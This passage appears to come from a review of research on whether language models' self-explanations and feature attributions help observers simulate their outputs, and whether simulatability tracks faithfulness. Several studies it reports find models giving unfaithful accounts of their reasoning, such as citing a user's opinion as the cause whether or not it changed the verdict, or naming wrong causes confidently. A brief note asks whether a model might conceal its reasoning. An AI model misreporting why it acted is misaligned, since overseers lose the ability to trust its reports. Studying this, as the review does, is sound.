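Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but with 700 predictions in each condition, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 percentage points, even if every prediction was independent. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of their written comments show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and, from this, wrongly predicted the model's answer to a question about police officers.

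Language models used as simulators seemed to benefit far more, with average gains of about 31 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But these simulators, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error. Explanations made the simulators guess more often, which may account for some of the gain.

When GPT-3.5-turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to questions written by GPT-4, chain-of-thought explanations raised its score from 47.6% to 80.7%. It made a prediction on 56.6% of questions without explanations and 91.4% with them, while the accuracy of those predictions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to predict, its scores would have been about 69% and 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. For GPT-4.1 on the same questions, the gain would fall from 15 points to 7.

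The explanations also made both simulators less likely to repeat the task model's original answer. On questions written by language models, they repeated GPT-4's original answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often when it was wrong. This is useful because an error on one question is a poor guide to the answer to another.

The kind of change that gave the largest gain from explanations depended on the simulator. GPT-3.5-turbo usually gained most on lexical substitutions, while scalar adjustment gave some of the largest and most stable gains for GPT-4.1. Choosing question types because they show larger gains would bias the test towards finding that explanations help, although Hong and Roth regard such types as better tests of explanations. It would be better to choose the kinds of change users care about and report the gain for each.

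### Sentences, tokens and reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers compared self-explanations with feature attributions. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second, randomly chosen question about the same passage.

The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Hong and Roth put the highest-ranked sentence, token or combination of the two into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another condition, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence. The table shows the simulation gain in percentage points, counting only exact matches with the task model's answer:

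| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template, sentence and tokens | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template, token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Whole sentences worked much better than single tokens, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that simulators usually gain more from phrases than from isolated words. Using the top three sentences raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Extra tokens made little difference on their own, and adding tokens to a sentence made it less useful.

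Fluent rewriting removed most of the gain from sentence attributions. The rewriter had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have dropped wording that the simulator could have used. The result shows that fluency cannot make up for lost information, but it does not show that fluency is harmful.

The large gain from chain of thought calls for caution. On StrategyQA, neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found a clear advantage over post-hoc explanations. Here, two questions about the same passage can be so similar that reasoning about one nearly answers the other. In one example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. A simulator can conclude that the passage doesn't answer the new question without learning anything specific about the task model.

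A model's reasoning also helped the simulator predict other models' answers. The gain from Llama's chain of thought was 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and averaged 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain carried over, which again suggests that the simulator mostly learned about the task.

### Training models to explain themselves

If self-explanations fall short, researchers can train models to write better ones by rewarding explanations that help a simulator. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this mainly with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. In each round, the model answers both an original question and a changed version. A simulator reads the reasoning for the original question and predicts the answer to the changed one. If it predicts wrongly, the task model rewrites its own reasoning,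 up to ten times, until the simulator succeeds. The model then trains on both kinds of reasoning:

$$L=-R\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)-\lambda R\log\big(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

Here $r^+$ is reasoning that led to a correct prediction, $r^-$ is reasoning that led to a wrong one, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are their answers. The first term makes helpful reasoning more likely, and the second makes misleading reasoning less likely. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction for better or worse, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

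In one version of the experiment, the original prompt contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the changed prompt leaves it out. Good reasoning should mention the cue when it changed the answer and not blame it otherwise. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because cues often have no effect and a simulator could do well by always assuming so. Hase and Potts therefore used the geometric mean of two rates:

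$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\cdot(1-\text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influential cues the simulator detects, and FPR is the share of harmless cues it wrongly flags. A simulator that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

Training raised this measure by about 35 points. In the other version, a language model wrote general variations of the question, and training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts kept only variations for which the task model and simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not succeed just by solving the question itself.

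The difference between 35 and 2 points suggests that the models mainly learned to report one familiar kind of influence. For cues, the rewriting step only adds a statement that the cue affected the answer. The improvement carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but not to cues that counted against one.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of causes, using more than 20,000 of the investigator's explanations for each model. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators on balance but made strong ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The models had learned to name specific causes and edits confidently, but they were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well without the explanations, so they lost accuracy when they followed a wrong one.

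In a test with a single known cause, users described a personal conflict and said who they thought was at fault, and Qwen3-8B agreed with them. When asked why, the trained model cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had changed its verdict, but also in 82% of cases where it had not.

Qwen3-8B did much better after training on yes/no questions about whether a given edit would change its behaviour. On the same conflicts, it predicted that removing the opinion would change the verdict in 82% of cases where it did and 9% of cases where it didn't. But on multiple-choice questions with cues, its false-alarm rate was still 53%. Learning to judge a proposed cause is evidently easier for a model than learning to name the right one, but a user who doesn't suspect the cause needs the model to name it.

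### Outputs longer than a label

Nearly all of these tests use questions with two possible answers. Chen and colleagues point out that longer outputs are harder to score. For example, if a model's explanation is that it includes named people and places in its summaries, many different summaries would fit, and a reader will rarely guess the actual text.

They suggest showing the reader the model's real output among fakes and asking which one is real. The difficulty would depend largely on the choice of fakes. In this example, the fakes should leave out names, because otherwise the explanation could not help the reader choose. Limpijankit and colleagues extended counterfactual simulation to generation tasks in 2025, but Mayne and colleagues still describe free-text generation as an open problem for their own measure.

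## Whether simulatability tracks faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues call their measure of simulation gain a faithfulness metric, while Sun and colleagues treat simulatability and faithfulness as different properties and measure them separately. The disagreement matters to anyone who has only a simulation gain and wants to know whether a model decided for the stated reason.

### The two positions

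Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Their two test conditions differ only in the explanation, so any rise in accuracy must come from useful information in the explanation about the model's behaviour. They compare this to methods such as LIME, whose simple models must also predict the complex model's outputs near a given input. According to Sia and colleagues, LAS rests on a similar assumption that explanations are faithful if they make a model easier to simulate.

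*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that usefulness and faithfulness are separate. Its example is an imagined heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

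The same heatmap would do well in forward simulation. Suppose there are two labels, the model is right 80% of the time, and the observer always knows the correct answer. Without the heatmap, the observer correctly predicts 80% of the model's outputs. With it, the observer switches to the other label whenever the heatmap highlights punctuation, and correctly predicts all of them.

A gain in prediction accuracy shows that the explanation helped the observer predict the model's outputs, but not that it describes how the model reached them. To infer faithfulness from such a gain, a researcher needs what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They describe this assumption without endorsing it, and they list forward simulation among the tests that depend on it.

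Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They accept that every explanation simplifies and so can't be perfectly faithful. They call for graded measures that could show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Sia and colleagues cite them for the view that faithfulness measures should focus on usefulness to the user. But Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines describe users' performance as "unrelated to faithfulness".

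### A false explanation that predicts well

Suppose a lender's model approves or refuses loans by postcode alone, and an explanation states that it approves everyone who earns more than a certain amount. Among 1,000 applicants, the two rules agree on 900:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode the model approves | 650 | 50 |
| Postcode the model refuses | 50 | 250 |

The model approves 700 people, so an observer who knows only the approval rate can guess "approved" every time and be right for 70%. An observer who applies the income rule is right for 650 of the approvals and 250 of the refusals, or 90%. The explanation improves the observer's accuracy by 20 points even though it gives the wrong cause.

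Correcting for leakage doesn't help, because a general rule about income doesn't reveal any one applicant's result. If an observer who saw only the rule also guessed "approved" every time, LAS would be about 38 points, the average of a 7-point loss among approved applicants and an 83-point gain among refused ones.

The errors in the remaining 10% of cases don't reveal that the explanation is unfaithful either, because a list of postcodes that left out a few areas would identify the right cause and could have the same error rate. Forward accuracy alone can't distinguish a simplified account of the real process from an accurate account of something that merely correlates with it.

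Counterfactual simulation can make the distinction if the experimenter changes the right things. Suppose the observer without an explanation repeats the model's original decision, and the observer with the explanation applies the income rule to the changed application. If every applicant's income, postcode or both switch to the other category, the results are:

| What changes | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
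|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 100% | 10% | −90 points |
| Postcode only | 0% | 10% | +10 points |
| Both | 0% | 90% | +90 points |

The false explanation produces a loss only when income alone changes. When only the postcode changes, it leads to the wrong prediction 90% of the time, but the gain is still positive because the baseline is always wrong. A test with equal numbers of all three changes would give the false explanation a gain of about 3 points.

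The choice of changed inputs therefore matters at least as much as the decision to use them. Mayne and colleagues paired real records that differed in up to two features, partly because changing one concept at a time misses how features interact. That is a good reason to include joint changes, but if two features usually change together in the data, real pairs will include few cases that show which one the model used. A test of the lender's explanation would need to change income alone, even if that made some applications unusual.

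Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that better predictions alone do not confirm that an explanation gives the model's true criteria. To test this, they substituted explanations from other models, and about nine-tenths of the gain in prediction remained. In the lender's case, another model could easily offer income as a plausible reason without any information about this model, and the observer's predictions would improve just as much.

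They also examined which feature changes were associated with highly misleading explanations, defined as those that misled all five simulators. For each feature, they calculated a relative risk by dividing the rate of such explanations when the feature changed by the rate when it stayed the same.

If a model relied on race but cited income in its explanations, its relative risk for race should tend to be above 1. In the income dataset, the relative risk was close to 1 for race, sex and age, about 1.3 for occupation, and higher than 1 for education, which the paper gives as both 1.4 and 1.6. For breast cancer, it was highest for radiation therapy, at 1.83, and close to 1 for the degree of malignancy, which influenced the models' answers most.

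Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant features and are not hiding social bias. The results fit this conclusion, but a value near 1 for race could also mean that changing race rarely changed the answer, so the model would have had little to hide. The study also leaves open whether results from ordinary questions would apply to a model with a reason to conceal its reasoning.

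### A true explanation that does not help

A faithful explanation can also fail to help someone predict the model's outputs. Suppose the lender's model calculates a score from 300 features, and the explanation lists all 300 weights correctly. A person who can't do the sum will go on guessing "approved" and score 70%, for a gain of zero. A computer program given the same list could score 100%, for a gain of 30 points, even though the explanation is no more faithful than before.

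Similarly, in the study of fake hotel reviews, highlights showed a linear model's actual weights but did not significantly improve people's predictions. A simulator can also show no gain because it can already do the task and so ignores the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' principle therefore needs to be qualified to say that a faithful explanation should help an observer who can use it and does not already know what it contains.

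### Faithfulness and simulatability in one experiment

Sun and colleagues measured both properties for the same three kinds of input feature explanation. For faithfulness, they replaced tokens with a mask symbol and checked the task model's output. If $f(x)$ is its output on input $x$ and $T$ is the set of tokens in the explanation, each input scores 1 or 0 on two tests:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\mathbb{1}[f(x\setminus T)\neq f(x)],\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\mathbb{1}[f(T)=f(x)]$$

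In the violin example, if the explanation is the span pair "playing a violin" and "a musician", the comprehensiveness test masks those five words and the sufficiency test masks everything else. Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with up to three span pairs, used the same number of tokens for the other explanations, and averaged the scores.

Higher comprehensiveness scores are better. Higher sufficiency scores are also better according to the formula, but lower is better according to the paper's chart captions. The formula and captions would be consistent if the charts show how often the prediction changed instead of how often it stayed the same. The paper reports the scores only in charts, so it is unclear whether the ranking used the right direction.

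Sun and colleagues compared the explanations in 12 settings, which combine two task models, two datasets and three attribution methods. The table shows how often each kind of explanation came first. Sun and colleagues report the counts for faithfulness, except the 2 for token pairs on sufficiency, which was obtained by subtraction. The other counts come from their detailed results.

| Test | Span pairs | Token pairs | Single tokens |
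|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Sufficiency | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Overlap with words that people highlighted | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulatability, symbol insertion | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The kind of explanation that did best on simulatability usually wasn't the one that did best on comprehensiveness. Span pairs won on simulatability in 10 of the 12 settings, or 9 by Sun and colleagues' count, but never on comprehensiveness. The same kind of explanation can therefore have won on both in at most 2 settings, or 3 by their count.

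Simulatability agrees better with sufficiency. Span pairs must have scored best on both tests in at least 5 settings, or at least 4 by the paper's count. But this agreement is meaningless if the sufficiency ranking used the wrong direction.

Sun and colleagues explain the comprehensiveness results by saying that span pairs include neighbouring words that contribute little to the prediction, so masking them wastes part of a fixed number of tokens. But they think the same words help the simulator by giving context, so the two tests could conflict. For example, "playing a violin" may help a simulator more than three separate important words, even if the task model made little use of "a".

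Span pairs also did well on overlap with human highlights, which Sun and colleagues use as a sign of plausibility. The same type of explanation ranked first on both overlap and simulatability in 7 of the 12 settings. Simulatability thus tracked plausibility more closely than it tracked comprehensiveness. But overlap is a weak measure, because single tokens often scored below a random selection.

The most comprehensive attribution method does not always give the largest simulation gain. For single-token explanations of BERT, attention was the most comprehensive method but never gave the largest gain on either dataset in either format. For BART, Shapley values were the most comprehensive and gave the largest gain in three of four comparisons. Pruthi and colleagues' rankings by simulation gain agreed only moderately with these two faithfulness tests.

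Sun and colleagues' comparison shows that the best kind of explanation on one test need not be the best on another. It cannot establish how strongly simulatability and faithfulness correlate, because it covers only three kinds of explanation and its 12 settings share models and data, so they aren't independent. Counting wins also ignores the size of each difference, and some simulatability wins depended on the format.

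The faithfulness tests also used up to three span pairs, while the simulators received only one. The most important span pair might be more or less comprehensive than the top three together.

Comparing averages doesn't show whether more comprehensive explanations of the same kind help simulators more. Span pairs could be less comprehensive than single tokens on average, and the most comprehensive span pairs could still help simulators more than other span pairs do. To find out, researchers would need to score each explanation on comprehensiveness and on how much it helps simulators, then correlate the scores within each kind.

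### Whether the faithfulness tests are reliable

A disagreement between simulatability and comprehensiveness counts against simulatability only if comprehensiveness measures faithfulness well. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) found that tests of faithfulness often contradict one another. For one film review, sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while a test that counted how many important words had to be removed before the prediction changed ranked it first.

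To compare the tests, they introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. If $u$ is more faithful than $v$, written $u\succ v$, the diagnosticity of a test $F$ is:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Here $u\succ_F v$ means $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful than $v$. If ties are rare, a test that chose at random would score about 0.5.

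Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from standard attribution methods with random importance scores. The attribution method's explanation is very likely more faithful because it is computed from the model. They proved that if it is more faithful with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$ in each pair, the estimated diagnosticity is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

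In Chan and colleagues' comparison, which did not include simulatability, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were more diagnostic than the other tests and needed fewer runs of the model. A year later, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reported less favourable results, with an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Versions that perturb the tokens' vectors instead of removing whole tokens scored 0.529 and 0.462, still close to chance.

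Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, suggests the same problem exists for chain-of-thought reasoning. Training a model to do better on one faithfulness test did not consistently improve its results on others, and the thesis concludes that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness. A low correlation between simulatability and any one test is therefore hard to interpret.

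Random importance scores are also easy to detect. A test could reliably detect them and still accept the lender's income explanation, which is wrong but matches 90% of the model's decisions.

### Models with the same answer and different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a harder comparison for explanations written as sentences, because random text would be obviously wrong. They edited the information stored in a language model to create two versions of the model that give the same answer for different reasons.

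For example, they can edit one version to encode Berlin as the capital of France and the other to encode London. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both should answer "no". The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first version, and "London is the capital of France" is faithful only to the second.

In the main experiments, they edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. They wrote most of the explanations to match the edits, either with templates or with GPT-4o, instead of relying on the models to mention them. There were four tasks:

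- In fact-checking, both versions reject a statement because of different false beliefs.
- In analogies such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", one version can rely on both cities being capitals, while the other can rely only on their being cities in those countries.
- In object counting, the versions classify different objects as fruit but arrive at the same number.
- In multi-step reasoning, the versions differ in one fact that does not change the final answer.

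If $\bar{M}$ is the edited model under test, $\bar{e}$ is the explanation faithful to it, $\tilde{e}$ is the unfaithful one, and $Z$ is the set of pairs, the causal version of diagnosticity is:

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{e},\tilde{e})\in Z}\mathbb{1}\big[F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{e})>F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{e})\big]$$

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven faithfulness measures, including simulatability, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The simulator was Llama-3.2-3B, which predicted the answer with and without the explanation. They compared every score with a chance level of 0.5. The scores for simulatability were far below it:

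| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Analogies | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Object counting | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The multi-step task has 200 questions, so 0.005 means the faithful explanation scored higher in one case. No other measure beat chance in every task with both models either. One measure, which compares the input tokens that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation, ranged from 0.345 to 0.898 on explanations given after the answer.

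### Why simulatability scored near zero

Scores this low look damning, but they follow from the design. Zaman and Srivastava scored simulatability for each question as the simulator's result with the explanation minus its result without it. The result without an explanation is the same for both explanations, so it cancels out of the comparison:

$$F(\bar{e})-F(\tilde{e})=\mathbb{1}[y\mid x,\bar{e}]-\mathbb{1}[y\mid x,\tilde{e}]$$

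The faithful explanation scores higher only if the simulator predicts the answer $y$ correctly with it and incorrectly with the other explanation. But both explanations support the same answer. A simulator will predict "no" for Paris whether it reads "Berlin is the capital of France" or "London is the capital of France". The explanations therefore tie, and the strict inequality in the formula counts ties as failures, so a perfect simulator would score zero.

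The chance level of 0.5 is also wrong for this kind of score. A simulator that tossed a coin for each prediction would be right with one particular explanation and wrong with the other 25% of the time. If each prediction were independently right with probability $p$, the figure would be $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

Counting each tie as half a success would bring the scores close to 0.5 but not much above it. Even if the unfaithful explanation never scored higher than the faithful one, the highest score would be 0.539, for Gemma on fact-checking, and no other score would exceed 0.51.

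Ties lowered other measures as well. Four of the seven measures alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. When Zaman and Srivastava scored these measures as yes or no, the values with Qwen ranged from 0.004 to 0.278. When they used the change in the answer's probability, the values ranged from 0.432 to 0.824. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic. But removing ties would by itself produce much of this increase, since even an uninformative measure would rise from near zero to about 0.5.

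A continuous version of simulatability, which they did not report, would not solve the underlying problem. The simulator sees the question and an explanation and has to predict "no", and nothing in that task depends on which edited model gave the answer. If the explanation about Berlin makes the simulator more confident, it will score higher whichever model is under test, even though it is unfaithful to the London model. Averaged over both models, diagnosticity therefore can't exceed 0.5 under any scoring rule. This applies wherever each explanation is faithful to only one of the two models, which excludes the analogies, because Paris is a city in France for both.

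Zaman and Srivastava's other checks fit this account. Simulatability stayed at 0.02 or below for Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It was at most 0.083 when the models wrote their own explanations, and at most 0.022 when the researchers edited the models' weights instead of the prompt.

Another limitation is that the edits did not always work. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogies, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are doubtful for the analogies.

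The near-zero scores therefore do not measure how well simulatability usually tracks faithfulness. Like the lender's case, though, they illustrate that forward simulation cannot distinguish a true reason from a false one when both lead to the same output.

A counterfactual question could distinguish them. If the experimenter asks the Berlin model "Is Berlin the capital of France?", it should answer "yes". A simulator given the explanation about Berlin will predict this correctly, and one given the explanation about London will predict "no". If the simulator is perfect and the edits succeed, the pair of explanations that scored 0 in forward simulation would score 1. Zaman and Srivastava did not run this version, which would be a fairer test of counterfactual measures such as Mayne and colleagues'.

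### Checking what an explanation implies

Sia and colleagues' alternative to LAS also asks a new question, but it replaces the simulator with rules of logic. The rules apply to natural language inference, and the expected answer depends on the original label:

- For entailment, the explanation treats two terms as equivalent. Swapping one for the other should leave the label as entailment.
- For contradiction, the explanation distinguishes two terms. Swapping them should change the label to entailment.
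- For neutral pairs, there are two new hypotheses. One should produce entailment and the other should stay neutral.

Suppose the premise is that a man is playing a violin, the hypothesis is that he is playing a drum, and the task model outputs contradiction. The explanation is "a violin is not a drum". The test changes the hypothesis to "he is playing a violin", so the task model should now output entailment. If it still outputs contradiction, its behaviour doesn't fit the explanation.

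The score is one minus the distance $d$ between the task model's probabilities for the new hypothesis, $p(\hat{y}^{\text{cf}})$, and the expected label, $p(y^{\text{cf}})$:

$$\text{FTC}=1-d\big(p(\hat{y}^{\text{cf}}),p(y^{\text{cf}})\big)$$

FTC stands for "Faithfulness-Through-Counterfactuals". The test uses no simulator, but it still relies on an outside model, because the language model GPT-Neo writes the new hypotheses from a few examples.

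To compare FTC with LAS, Sia and colleagues deliberately created bad explanations. Their task model classified pairs in which the premise was a picture. A separate model, based on GPT-2, wrote the explanations, and they withheld part of its input:

| What the explanation writer received | LAS | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, premise and label | 0.047 | 0.126 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | −0.200 |
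| Premise only | −0.063 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | −0.245 |

An explanation written from the label alone can't refer to anything specific in the picture or the hypothesis, except by luck. Yet these explanations scored highest on LAS and lowest on FTC. Sia and colleagues report no margins of error, and the 2-point difference in LAS could be noise. Even so, LAS did not penalise explanations that could hardly have described the reason for a particular decision.

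This tests sensitivity to missing information more than it tests faithfulness. The explanation writer was separate from the task model and had no access to its internal computation, so even the explanations in the first row may not describe how the task model decided.

In another experiment, people wrote the new hypotheses and labelled them. Sia and colleagues checked whether each measure gave higher scores when the task model agreed with these labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation, FTC scored between 0.63 and 0.75 across the kinds of hypothesis, and LAS between 0.41 and 0.59. They note that FTC's advantage is expected, because it is calculated in much the same way as this test. These results exclude cases in which most annotators disagreed with the label that logic predicted. Including those cases gave what they call negative results, which they attribute to poor human explanations.

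FTC can also give a high score to a true statement that played no part in the decision. In one of Sia and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal". A competent classifier that accepted this hypothesis should also accept the new one, "The animal is barking at the girl", even if it based its original answer only on "barking" and "girl". Passing the test shows that the model's answers are consistent with the explanation, but not that the explanation gives the reason for them.
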